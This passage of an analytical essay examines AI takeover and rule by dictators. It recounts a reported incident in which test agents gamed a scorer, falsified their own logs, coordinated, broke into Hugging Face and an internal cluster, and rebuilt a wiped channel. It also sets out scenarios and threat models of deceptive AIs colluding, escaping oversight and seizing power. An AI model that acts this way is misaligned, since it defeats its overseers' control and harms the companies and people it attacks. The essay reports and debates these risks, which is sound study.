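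Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without solving it. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained the flag, so they set out to deceive the scorer. One agent took the lead and sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Others became recruiters, who looked for agents that had nearly used up their computing budget and pressed them to run experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks but help the rest. When agents began accidentally impersonating one another, some started signing their messages cryptographically.

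The company Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were looking for records there of how the scorer worked. On 10 July one of them found working login details exposed on the internet, and the next day the agents used previously unknown security flaws to get in. About 700 agents joined the attack. They ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

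OpenAI did not stop the attack. Early on 12 July many of the agents' runs ended at once, including those of every coordinator that Wijk and colleagues had identified, and the investigators don't know why. The agents had also found little that helped them with the scorer. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July. Agents then gained administrator access to a research cluster on OpenAI's own network. A security alert drew attention to them only on 19 July, and OpenAI began to shut down the tests. It linked the agents to the attack on Hugging Face the next day, and deactivated and encrypted the internal research model behind about 95 per cent of them.

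Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several early signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. Agents left their first messages in May, and one team saw some of this activity later that month. In early July, the agents' traffic crashed the software service. The security staff who rebuilt it wiped the message board without understanding what it was, and agents soon set up another.

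### What the agents wanted

The two accounts differ slightly on the motive. OpenAI says a main cause was agents looking online for solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mostly wanted to understand the scorer, since many already had the flag and were sure their task had no legitimate solution. Either way, the agents were trying to pass a test. The effort was pointless, because OpenAI's version of the scorer never checked how an agent had obtained its flag.

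Some agents wrote that the attack was outside the scope of their task, or unethical, but joined anyway to help the others. When one agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's system, another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission. Mythos 5.1 is similarly vulnerable to false claims of authority.

Agents also falsified records of their own actions, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts contained at least one false entry. The false entries that investigators found were small, obvious attempts. In a summary of the full report, Greenblatt (2026) writes that the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive humans, since their target was the automated scorer. They made little effort to hide their written reasoning, where anyone could read the plan.

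The investigation has weaknesses. The transcripts were far too long for the three investigators to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to search and summarise them. About 5 per cent of the agents in the incident ran on the same model. The investigators caught it making mistakes and describing malicious acts too charitably, and they can't rule out that it misled them deliberately. OpenAI also chose the period they could examine and could remove confidential information from their report, although the investigators say they noted any important removal.

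### An early takeover attempt, or bad engineering?

Much of what happened resembles the early stages of an AI takeover. Agents that were supposed to be isolated found one another, divided the work, acquired powers nobody had given them, and rebuilt their message board after OpenAI wiped it. Some sacrificed their own task for the group. OpenAI writes that some stopped thinking about their tasks and instead collected logins, access and information that might be useful to the group. The standard argument about power-seeking predicts this behavior. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and says that models can now cause real loss of control.

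On the other reading, OpenAI gave very persistent agents impossible tasks, left a way out of their enclosure and forgot to watch them. It had also switched off many of the safeguards that its customers' models have. When it later ran similar tests with the standard ChatGPT set-up, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell more than 100-fold in some cases. OpenAI also says that its current monitoring system would have raised the alarm more than a day before the breach, but this claim deserves some caution because the company improved its monitors after it knew what to look for. The agents' aims also support this reading. A Hugging Face employee who helped to investigate told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Some agents volunteered to crash their own runs, so they were not trying to survive, let alone to govern anyone.

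The engineering explanation accounts better for the incident, but it is still worrying because the agents did the damage without seeking power. Dictators are also unusually likely to set impossible tasks. During China's Great Leap Forward, local officials who could not meet the grain quotas reported harvests that didn't exist. An AI ordered to eliminate all dissent by the end of the year might falsify its figures in the same way, and it might break into other ministries' systems to make the figures look right. The ruler would then have lost control of part of his government, even though the AI was only trying to satisfy him.

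The agents' behaviour is also evidence about correlated failure. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent joined it. They behaved much more like the ruler's hundred identical commanders than like a hundred independent ones. But a few agents read the same messages and refused, and one or more took destructive action to stop a transfer of private data. Contact with other agents seems to have mattered a great deal, since OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and most never used the board. OpenAI had tried to keep its agents apart, as rulers do with their commanders, but the agents found a way to talk within a day.

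Nobody knows whether the agents would have done something worse if it had helped them pass. An agent that will break into a company for a better score might stop short of harming people, or might never have had a reason to consider it. Wijk and colleagues had no mandate to examine that question or how the behaviour had arisen in training.

Once OpenAI understood what was happening, its choice prevailed. It stopped the tests and locked the model away. By the test for the locus of control, OpenAI lost control of its agents for several days but never lost the power to replace them. Governments are in a similar position with the systems they use today. Amsterdam scrapped its fraud detector, and Rama could abolish his AI minister. No AI has displaced a ruler, but no ruler is known to have given an AI command of his army either, so we can infer little from these cases about what would happen if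 one did.

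## Scenarios and forecasts: who is expected to end up in control

People have to rely on imagination and judgement to predict what would happen if a ruler put an AI in command of his army. Some have written detailed scenarios, and others have estimated how likely each outcome is.

### Two endings of one story

The best-known scenario is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI takes over more and more of the company's research. A Chinese rival with a stolen copy of an earlier OpenBrain model stays close behind. By autumn 2027 OpenBrain's best system, Agent-4, does research far faster than any human team, and its overseers find signs that it is deceiving them. The story splits when a committee of company executives and government officials must decide whether to keep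 using Agent-4.

In one ending, the committee votes six to four to carry on, because China is so close behind. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4 rather than the company. Agent-5 gives excellent advice and soon works throughout the US government and armed forces. China's best AI is misaligned too. The two systems negotiate a peace treaty for their governments, with a jointly designed AI to enforce it, but the new AI instead enforces a bargain the two systems have made with each other. In 2030 the new AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

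The two AIs don't need the same goal for this to work. *Could a company overpower nations?* (Cotra, 2026) uses this ending to illustrate how misaligned systems running rival armies might cooperate to displace both governments. Cotra expects every army to come to depend entirely on AI to defend against other countries' AI, and she expects developers to train these systems in broadly similar ways.

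In this ending, Agent-5 gains control long before anyone dies. For some time after the vote, officials could still switch it off, but they are pleased with it and see no reason to. By the time they have a reason, it has the robots and weapons to stop them. Checking whose choice prevails in a disagreement would not have warned them earlier, because they and the AI appeared to agree.

In the other ending, the committee votes six to four to slow down. Researchers cut the channel that copies of Agent-4 use to communicate, catch it lying and shut it down. They return to an older model and develop successors whose reasoning people can read. The president brings the other American companies' computing power under OpenBrain's control, which leaves the committee in control of aligned superintelligence with no domestic rival. Humans have kept control of AI, but power has passed from voters, Congress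 and the courts to the committee. Elections continue, but a few people, most of them unelected, could prevent them if they agreed to.

In both endings of *AI 2027*, the Chinese government loses power to its own AI. In the second, the Chinese system makes a secret deal with the American one and sabotages the Communist Party's efforts to suppress pro-democracy protests. A bloodless coup follows, then elections, and eventually a world government that the United States dominates. In this ending, AI replaces a dictatorship with a democracy, but it does so for its own reasons and a foreign power gains the most.

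This outcome assumes that Beijing never aligns its best system. Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote no ending in which an authoritarian government with obedient AI gets ahead of the democracies. They wrote the catastrophic ending first, then added the other to show a more hopeful way the story could go.

In February 2026 they graded their predictions for 2025. On the quantities they could measure, progress had been roughly 65 per cent as fast as in the story, and most of their other predictions were on schedule. At that pace, the committee's vote would come about 46 months after publication instead of 30, in early 2029. Progress has sped up since then, if METR's findings at Anthropic are a good guide. But the grades cover technology and business in the first nine months of the story, so they don't test its predictions about who would obey whom in 2028.

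### How AI might overpower a government

Paul Christiano described a takeover in more general terms in November 2026 in the Hinton Lectures, a series on AI safety in Toronto. He means that AI systems with their own goals "call the shots", so that Donald Trump would have no more chance of stopping them than an ordinary citizen has of stopping the US military. Christiano helped invent a training technique that made ChatGPT possible, led safety at the US government's main AI agency from 2024 to 2026, and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he gave the lectures in a personal capacity.

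His account starts with AI automating AI research. According to BetaKit (2026), a technology news site, he told his audience that AI had produced more advances in mathematics during October than the previous decade had, and asked what would happen if the same occurred in machine learning. Machine learning is messier and needs more computing power, but companies are investing far more in automating it. He thinks that within four years the world could have billions of AI systems that think much faster than people and outperform the best humans at everything.

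These systems might have the wrong aims because developers train them by rewarding high scores. Christiano says models increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get those scores, and that penalties for cheating sometimes teach them to cheat more cleverly. If a task is hard enough, the surest way to score well is to take control of whatever does the scoring. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents gained control of the cluster that ran their own evaluation. Christiano thinks they followed almost the same path as a takeover attempt would, except that they didn't regard humans as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely.

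If a more capable system seized the scoring process, the company would try to take the process back, which would give the system a reason to act against the company. The blogger thezvi, in a commentary on an interview with Christiano, suggests that such a system might compromise the entire company, ideally without anyone noticing, and then go further to protect what it had gained. It could use cyberattacks, manipulate people, invent weapons, and commandeer robots and infrastructure to take on a government.

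By then, switching the system off might be hard. People would have to agree to do it, and the AI could disrupt their attempts to organise. Any country or company that gave up its AI would also be at a disadvantage against those that didn't. If a developer stopped using a dangerous model, a foreign state might steal it and run it with fewer precautions. Control could pass to the AI without a vote or any other event to mark the moment, unlike in *AI 2027*. It passes once a shutdown would fail or have consequences that nobody in charge would accept, and the people in charge might not discover this until they tried.

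If this happened in a dictatorship, the dictator could order a shutdown without consulting a parliament or defending the decision in court. But his engineers might be afraid to tell him that a shutdown was needed, and he might have few officers left to carry out the order.

The weakest part of the account is the step from capturing a computer cluster to capturing a state. Thezvi finds the step plausible but suspects that many people don't, and lists several ways the process might stop. The AI might have no further use for the cluster once it got its reward, decide that going further was too risky, or be detected while people could still undo the damage. The July incident can't show whether an AI would go that far, because those agents were only trying to pass a test.

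Christiano puts the chance of a takeover at "something like a coin flip" if developers build AI as quickly and easily as they can. He hopes the real probability is much lower, because he doesn't expect them to go quite that fast, but he considers the risk "exceptionally high" even with realistic government policies. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the risk for the next year alone is closer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent. In the same interview, he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if nobody slows down.

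### Fewer than 25 people

Christiano mainly worries that AI will stop obeying people. In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, first published in Forethought's newsletter, nonplus (2026) assumes that AI will obey and asks how few people might end up giving it orders. The author estimates a chance of about 23 per cent that fewer than 25 people will control humanity's future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and somebody solves alignment.

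Power has never been nearly that concentrated. 80,000 Hours points out that no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income, no company earns even 1 per cent, and more than two billion people live in electoral democracies. But a limit of 25 people allows for a small ruling group as well as a lone dictator. China's Politburo had 24 members when the Communist Party chose it in 2022, and the committee in *AI 2027* would be well within the limit.

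Most of the 23 per cent involves a head of government. In one of the two largest routes, an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI. Its ruler already controls the army, the courts and the press at home, so he would not need a coup. His difficulty would be getting far enough ahead that foreign governments could neither resist him nor sabotage his data centres.

In the other major route, the elected leader of a democracy joins forces with a leading AI company. They might make effective partners because the leader has the army and legal authority that the company lacks, but needs the company to build the AI. The government is also the body most likely to stop a company from becoming too powerful, and here its leader would be part of the plan.

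Company leaders get only about 8 per cent, or roughly a third of the total. Nonplus thinks a company would struggle to get past its own government, which can see it becoming dangerous and has the means to intervene. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon supports part of this reasoning, since the US government showed it was willing to punish an AI company over a contract. But the government may not notice the danger if a company keeps its best models secret, a risk Forethought stressed in its report on coups. Cotra is also more worried about companies. The leading ones are currently within a few months of each other, but she thinks if AI began to improve itself rapidly, the leader could gain unprecedented power even if its systems were aligned.

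The 23 per cent comes partly from the author's gut estimates and partly from a simple model, whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. Breaking a question into parts can expose bad reasoning, but the estimate for each part is still a guess. If a route has three steps, and the author gives each a 60 to 80 per cent chance, given the steps before it, the chance of all three is anywhere from 22 to 51 per cent. Nonplus says the ranges around the estimates are wide.

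The estimate also leaves out many outcomes that would matter to people living under a dictator. If AI allowed twenty rulers to entrench themselves in twenty countries, but none could dominate the others, fewer than 25 people would rule a large part of humanity. The estimate would not include this outcome, because the rulers would not be deciding humanity's future jointly. It would also exclude rule by a class of a thousand people. The chance that AI will help at least one dictator stay in power could therefore be far higher than 23 per cent.

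### Why the two estimates do not add up to 73 per cent

The 23 per cent chance of rule by fewer than 25 people applies only if someone solves alignment, so adding it to Christiano's 50 per cent does not show that ordinary people have a 27 per cent chance of keeping any influence. If the chance of solving alignment is 50 per cent, the chance of such rule is 11.5 per cent across all worlds with superintelligence.

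To compare this with AI takeover, we also need to know how likely a takeover is if nobody solves alignment. The table shows the results for a 100% chance and a 50% chance. It assumes that an aligned AI never takes over, and that no small group controls the future if alignment fails.

| Chance that someone solves alignment | Fewer than 25 people in control | AI in control, if takeover is certain without alignment | AI in control, if takeover has an even chance without alignment |
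|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.6% | 80% | 40% |
| 50% | 11.5% | 50% | 25% |
| 80% | 18.4% | 20% | 10% |
| 90% | 20.7% | 10% | 5% |

On these figures, AI takeover is more likely than rule by a tiny group unless the chance of solving alignment exceeds about 81 per cent, or 69 per cent under the milder assumption. Two people who agree about politics may therefore disagree about which danger is greater, because they differ on how likely alignment is to be solved.

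The table can't fully reconcile the two forecasts. Christiano's coin flip applies to development at full speed, while the 23 per cent covers every way aligned superintelligence might arrive by 2100. The 23 per cent in the second column may also change. For example, if governments solved alignment by merging all the companies into one project, they would make it easier for a few people to seize control. The same world could also count towards both outcomes at different times. A president and his allies might rule for ten years with AI that seemed aligned, then discover that it wasn't.

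Neither figure clearly covers a voluntary handover of government to AI. Axios reported that executives at rival companies were criticising what they saw as a common view inside Anthropic, that humanity should surrender some decisions to superintelligent AI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, denied holding this view. He called turning governance over to AI "a terrible idea" and said the case against autocracy applies to it word for word, in a statement that thezvi's *Being Against Handoverism* quotes in full. Kulveit and colleagues worry that gradual disempowerment could have much the same result without anyone intending it.

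### What AI researchers expect

Surveys have asked thousands of researchers questions like those Christiano and nonplus addressed. For the largest, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 people in autumn 2023, all of whom had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. About 15 per cent of those invited took part.

One question asked how much concern each of several scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. For "authoritarian rulers use AI to control their population", 73 per cent of respondents chose "substantial" or "extreme" concern. These answers don't show how likely respondents thought the scenario was. A respondent might have thought it fairly unlikely but very bad, or might have thought it had already happened in Xinjiang. The scenario also requires only that rulers use AI against their subjects, which is much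 less than replacing a ruling coalition or dominating the world.

Grace and colleagues did ask some respondents how likely it was that humans' inability to control advanced AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10 per cent. They asked others how likely future AI advances were to cause the same outcome, without specifying how, and the median answer was 5 per cent.

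These answers can't both be right, because loss of control is only one way AI could cause the outcome, so the broader question should get at least as high an answer. Mentioning a specific cause probably made the disaster easier to imagine. The questions also combine extinction with disempowerment, which would be very different outcomes for a dictator, since he could survive losing power to his AI. It is also unclear whether respondents would count one man ruling the world with aligned AI as disempowerment of the species.

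Wording had a much larger effect when the same survey asked about timing. The researchers surveyed gave even odds that machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about every *occupation*, the date was 2116, although an occupation is essentially a collection of tasks. Researchers may know a great deal about AI and still not have stable opinions on such questions.

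### Would the public accept an AI government?

An AI that took power, or a president who wanted to give it power, would have an easier time if people preferred AI to politicians. In January 2021 IE University in Spain asked 2,769 people in eleven countries how they would feel about cutting the number of national parliamentarians and giving those seats to an AI with access to their data. Of the European respondents, 51 per cent were in favour. Support was 66 per cent in Spain and 75 per cent in China, while 69 per cent of respondents in Britain and 60 per cent in the United States were opposed.

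The average sample in the eleven countries was only about 250 people, so a national result could easily be wrong by six percentage points. The question was also about giving an AI only some of the seats in a parliament, where human members could still outvote it. The Chinese figure is especially hard to interpret. China's voters don't choose their national legislature in competitive elections, so respondents there were considering replacing a different kind of politician. They may also have been careful about what they told a pollster.

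Two years earlier, IE University had asked Europeans whether they would let an AI make important decisions about running their country, and only a quarter were in favour. Opinion might have changed between the surveys, but the wording more likely explains much of the difference. Having fewer politicians is an easy idea to support, and someone annoyed with parliament may choose the AI as a protest.

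Americans seem wary of the technology that would make an AI government possible. In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 American adults, and 64 per cent said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. The institute campaigns against superintelligence, so it had an interest in the result. Even so, the survey suggests that the American public is not eager to be governed by an AI.

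None of these people had lived under an AI government, and the IE surveys predate ChatGPT. Their answers would probably change if an AI had run a neighbouring country, well or badly, for five years. In a dictatorship, public opinion might matter less at first, because the ruler could hand over authority without asking anyone. But the AI might still seek legitimacy in the public's eyes, as the shoguns did.

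### Are the numbers worth anything?

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where we know the odds, from uncertainty, where we don't. An insurer can estimate the risk of a house fire from thousands of similar houses, but there are no past cases of superintelligence to estimate from. Christiano accepts that we have no reference class for judging whether takeover is "a 10% event or a 50% event", and says any number is somebody's subjective opinion.

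Estimates of the chance that a superintelligent AI will overthrow a government by its own decision depend on what we compare it to. If it is like earlier inventions, the chance is close to zero, because no invention has ever done this. The risk looks much higher if we compare it to the arrival of a far stronger army. Choosing either comparison means assuming an answer to the disputed question of whether AI would behave like a tool or a rival.

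Adding detail to a scenario can also make it more convincing while making it less likely. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend relations. The second group gave the higher estimate, though two events can't be more likely to happen together than one of them is to happen at all. *AI 2027* contains dozens of linked events. If a story depended on only ten, each with a 90 per cent chance given the ones before it, it would have about a 35 per cent chance of coming true.

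A scenario can be useful even if it won't come true in detail, because its writers have to explain how one event would lead to the next, and readers can then say which step they reject. But it is a poor guide to probability. Readers who finish *AI 2027* thinking that its catastrophic ending is likely may think so because they haven't tried to imagine many other endings.

The people who make these forecasts are also an unusual group, because someone who thinks AI takeover is absurd is unlikely to spend years studying it. At one extreme, members of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Eliezer Yudkowsky works, expect human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025, *The Problem*). In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, superforecasters, who had excellent records on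 shorter-term questions, put the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 at 0.38 per cent, while AI experts put it at 3 per cent.

The superforecasters' low figure is also open to doubt. They gave a 2.3 per cent chance that an AI would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6 per cent, but an AI did so in July 2025. Underestimating progress in mathematics doesn't prove that the superforecasters underestimated the danger of takeover, but it shows that sceptics can be badly wrong about AI too.

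According to Bensinger and colleagues, the Nobel Prize winner Geoffrey Hinton has called a 10 per cent chance that AI wipes out humanity within 20 years "a reasonable number", but has also said he thinks the existential risk is more than 50 per cent. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* gives his estimate as 10 to 20 per cent. Hinton has explained that the highest figure is his own view and that he lowers it because other people he respects are less worried. That is sensible, but a politician who quotes one of these figures without the explanation makes it look more precise than it is. All of the figures also concern extinction or existential risk, so they don't measure how likely people are to survive under an AI government.

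Forecasters reply that vague words are worse. In 1951 American intelligence analysts reported a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia. One of them, Sherman Kent, later asked his colleagues, who had all approved the wording, what odds they had had in mind. Their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent. If Christiano had said only that the risk was "high", his listeners might likewise have assumed very different odds.

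An estimate can also be useful when nobody can measure the true probability. Few governments would knowingly accept a 10 per cent chance of losing their country, so for many decisions the difference between 10 and 50 per cent matters far less than the difference between 10 per cent and one in ten thousand. People who refuse to give a number still have to act as if the chance were either large or tiny. Nonplus ends with a list of the questions whose answers would most change the estimates, so critics can argue about the assumptions instead of the total.

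In "The Politics of Superintelligence", an essay for the magazine *Noema*, James O'Sullivan of University College Cork objects that such predictions serve the people who make them. He argues that company leaders who convince everyone that a godlike machine is inevitable also make themselves look like the only people who can manage it. Voters and legislators then spend less time on what AI companies are already doing to workers, privacy and the environment.

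This warning is fair for some forecasts. When the head of an AI company says that superintelligence is coming, and that China will get it first unless his company hurries, he is also arguing for funding and light regulation. Such a prediction may also help cause what it predicts. In *AI 2027*, the committee keeps using Agent-4 because its members believe they are in a race, and real officials who have read the story may be more inclined to believe the same.

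But the objection doesn't fit some forecasters well. Christiano wants the industry to slow down now, although he sits on the board of the foundation connected to one of its largest companies. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to promise not to criticise it, though he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth. Such people may still gain attention, and donations for their organisations, from alarming predictions. Their motives are a good reason to check their arguments, but don't determine whether their forecasts are correct.

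Kokotajlo's track record can also be checked. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he published an essay describing the next five years of AI. Readers have since credited it with foreseeing much of the growth of chatbots and the huge sums companies would spend on them. His political predictions have held up less well. He expected AI-driven propaganda and censorship to divide the internet into separate ideological territories, which has happened far less than he described. Predicting who will hold power seems harder than predicting what AI will be able to do, even for someone who is good at the latter.

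## Moral argument: rule by an AI compared with rule by a dictator

People who work on alignment want humans to stay in control of AI, partly because they assume that humans would rule better than a misaligned AI. This assumption is easier to believe about the voters of a democracy than about a dictator.

### Why a human might be worse

*Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (Davidson, 2025) compares one person or a small group using AI to seize power with AI seizing power itself. Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's study of coups, calls the text a rough research note and leans towards thinking that AI takeover would be less bad.

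He finds today's models kinder, more patient and more honest than most people, and he attributes this to how models and people learned to behave. Evolution rewarded our ancestors for selfishness when they could get away with it, and everyday life often still rewards it. AI developers mostly reward models for being helpful and kind. They can also monitor a model's behaviour, and even some of its reasoning, far more closely than any society can monitor its members.

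Anyone who took over the world would probably also be worse than the average person. Davidson expects such people to have "dark triad" traits, meaning narcissism, ruthless manipulation and a lack of empathy. They might want revenge on old enemies or enjoy hurting people, whereas an AI with strange aims would have no particular reason to torture anyone. He concedes that many rulers are cruel for practical reasons, and that someone who already ruled the world would have less need to frighten people. But Stalin's worst purges came after he had defeated every serious rival.

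Davidson's description of kind models is already somewhat dated, for a reason he anticipated. He expected developers to rely more on automated tasks such as writing software, where a program gives the reward. Such training encourages a model to make steady progress, use resources well and finish on time, but not necessarily to be kind. An AI with mainly these drives might use the world's resources for something of almost no value to people. OpenAI's agents in the Hugging Face incident, which broke into another company's servers to pass a test, resemble this kind of AI more than the kind models Davidson described. He still expected some training in kindness to remain, and thought such an AI might waste much of the future but also create a lot of value.

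### What a takeover would reveal about the ruler

Davidson thinks AI values are likely to be better than human values on average but could also vary more. We know roughly what people enjoy and how cruel they can be, but much less about what a future AI might want. The worst possible AIs may therefore be much worse than the worst people, and they may also be the most likely to seize power. Developers would presumably have trained an AI not to seize power, so if one did, that would be evidence that its training had failed. Revising our estimate of its values in light of that evidence (conditioning) can make rule by an AI look worse than rule by a dictator, even if AI values are better on average.

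Suppose we score rulers from 0 (everyone dies) to 100 (life is excellent), using invented figures. Of every 100 people who might get the chance to take over, 90 are decent and would score 60, and the other 10 are cruel and would score 20. Of every 100 AI systems that developers might build, 90 are kind and would score 80, and the other 10 have alien aims and would score 0.

| Who seizes power | Average score of a human ruler | Average score of an AI ruler |
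|---|---|---|
| Anyone, with equal probability | 56 | 72 |
| Only cruel people and alien AIs | 20 | 0 |
| All of those, plus a third of the decent people and kind AIs | 50 | 60 |

As a ruler, an AI chosen at random scores 16 points higher than a person chosen at random. But if only cruel people and alien AIs seize power, the human scores 20 points higher.

Davidson doubts that a takeover would select so strongly for bad values in AI. Whether an AI seizes power depends largely on its *corrigibility*, its willingness to let people correct it, and a kind AI might lack this if it believed it could do more good in charge. A takeover would then be strong evidence that corrigibility training had failed, but only moderate evidence that the AI had bad aims. He expects human takeovers to select very strongly for cruelty. If only the cruel people seized power, while all ten alien AIs and four of the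 90 kind ones did, the average AI ruler would score about 23, narrowly above the human ruler.

The result depends heavily on the starting figures. If 90 of the 100 possible AIs were alien, the AI's average would be only 8, even if every kind AI also seized power. But a dictator who kept people alive to torture them might score below zero, and then even an AI that killed everyone would be less bad.

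### Objections to Davidson's argument

Readers debated the note on the forum LessWrong, where it appeared as *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*. Evan Hubinger, who led the work on sleeper agents, thought Davidson was right if alignment is easy and wrong if it is hard. He expected alignment to become harder as developers trained models more on results and less on human feedback.

Another commenter objected that a sufficiently capable AI would behave perfectly in training whatever its aims were, so its kindness would be almost no evidence of its values. Others argued about whether a model that always acts kindly is just playing a part, and one answered that a part someone never drops is who they are. That may be fair for ordinary conversations, but ruling the world would be unlike any situation in which anyone had observed the model.

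Several replies defended human rulers on the grounds that their values overlap with other people's. Hardly any competent person wants humanity to die out, and most of what people want, beyond food and shelter, involves other people. Even a tyrant who wants to be feared needs other people to be alive, whereas an AI might want nothing from people. Davidson expects AI to care about things that humans would at least recognise, but critics pointed to systems that had learned the wrong goal, such as a program that was supposed to identify tumours but had learned to identify the measuring rulers in the pictures.

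History may make human tyrants seem less dangerous than they would be with advanced AI. One commenter noted that Hitler protected his inner circle while murdering millions of others, but he needed that circle to stay in power. If he could have replaced anyone with a machine he liked better, he might have killed more than 95 per cent of humanity. This argument fits selectorate theory well. If a ruler with AI no longer needs his supporters, he loses one of his reasons for sparing them. He might still want human company, but the same commenter expected AI companions to be funnier, friendlier and more attractive than people.

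His opponent replied that even a horrible tyranny differs from extinction, because the survivors might one day live under something better. This reply is weaker if AI would enable the tyranny to last indefinitely.

The two kinds of takeover may also be hard to tell apart. A human usurper would see, decide and act largely through AI, and might become a figurehead without noticing. Humans would have trained an AI usurper, which would probably start out inside a human organisation. If someone ruled through AI connected directly to his brain, we could not assume that his goals would stay the same.

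The comparison gives AI companies a practical reason to secure their models. If a company decides that its best model is too dangerous to use but protects it badly, the model will end up with whoever is willing and able to steal it. That person or government may be a much worse ruler than average. Better security would make theft less likely and would also make it harder for the AI to escape.

### Fewer rulers, fewer values

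Even a well-meaning ruler might make a poor future if nobody else's values counted. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* estimates that very roughly 10,000 to a million people should share power if the only aim is to get close to the best possible future. This assumes that they differ as much as randomly chosen people do.

One reason is that exceptionally good people are rare. Suppose one person in 10,000 has the right values on reflection and would spend most of his resources on them. A random group of 25 rulers would have a 0.25 per cent chance of including such a person, while a group of 10,000 would have a 63 per cent chance. The others wouldn't have to share his values. If most of them cared little about distant galaxies, he could get those galaxies by giving up little in return, and fill them with flourishing societies. He would do less well if some others wanted the same galaxies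 for a different purpose.

A larger group of rulers can also pay for things that each of them values a little. Suppose each ruler values a coin spent on his private projects a thousand times as much as a coin spent on a shared good. A lone dictator would spend nothing on the shared good. But if 2,000 such rulers each contributed a coin, each would give up one coin's worth of private benefit and gain two coins' worth from the shared good.

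Finally, rulers need people who can contradict them. A lone dictator may hear only from courtiers and flattering AI systems that depend on him. Forethought thinks that having somewhere between ten and a hundred rulers with different opinions would solve most of this problem, provided they talked to one another.

Having more rulers also raises the risk that one of them will want to destroy everything. Forethought thinks it fairly unlikely that one person could do so, but if one person could, adding rulers beyond about 10,000 might do more harm than good.

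All these numbers rest on guesses. Forethought puts the share of exceptionally good people anywhere from one in four to one in a million. The calculation also leaves out the unfairness of concentrated power and the bad character of people who seize it, both of which are reasons to share power more widely. The members of a real conspiracy would probably resemble one another, so rule by 25 plotters might be little better than rule by one.

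Forethought's model is about human rulers, but much of the reasoning also applies to AI. A million copies of one AI might all share a single set of values. An AI ruler could study every moral tradition carefully, perhaps more fairly than any dictator would, but nobody else would have the power to make it act on what it learned.

### The dispute over a handover

In November 2026, leaders of the largest AI companies argued publicly about whether people should ever deliberately give AI such power. On 25 November, Axios published a story about Anthropic that relied on unnamed sources. According to Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI*, the story said that some employees associated with Dario Amodei believe humans will and should hand over authority safely rather than fight to keep it. Anthropic replied that Amodei has consistently supported human oversight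 and that it trains Claude to preserve that oversight.

Axios also cited an Anthropic slide from several years ago about the company's vision for a better world. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* quotes the slide more fully, including the bracketed phrase "utopia ruled by god in a box", and attributes it to Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan. A bracketed remark on a slide that old is weak evidence of the company's current plans, and it may have been a joke.

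In a reply that NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* prints in full, Amodei argues that the case against autocracy also rules out government by AI. He writes that since ancient Greece, supporters of autocracy have claimed that it makes faster and better decisions than democracy. He doubts this, but says that even if it were true, people should not trade legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security. He has mixed views on letting AI do particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, and wants limits on AI that builds its own successors.

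Some of his earlier remarks seem to conflict with his denial. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* reports that in February he said "we really want to turn it over" to AI in cases where lives depend on the decision. In late 2024 he predicted that AI systems would be leaders and give orders to humans. The February remark could apply to driving or surgery, and the 2024 remark was a prediction rather than a recommendation. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026) reports that he has also said people will want to stay in charge in many cases even if they make worse decisions. His record is therefore mostly consistent with his denial. But Anthropic could lose influence to its models without choosing to. It told investors that each version of Claude speeds up the development of the next, and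 that Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the contributions to its codebase in September.

Sam Altman took a position similar to Amodei's, though he presented himself as an opponent of Anthropic's outlook. He called it "a terrible sales pitch" to offer people a cure for cancer in exchange for all control over the future. In Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, rejected even a gradual handover of control. Altman added that preventing one would mean dealing with competitive pressure and with both accidental and intentional transfers of control.

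The Daily Beast's *AI Boss Makes Terrifying Proclamation* reports that a month earlier he had said the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for the benefits of AI and for people having agency. He meant harms such as hacks and scams, and he excluded a serious loss of control to AI. Amodei defends democracy in the same way, by accepting somewhat worse outcomes so that people can make their own choices.

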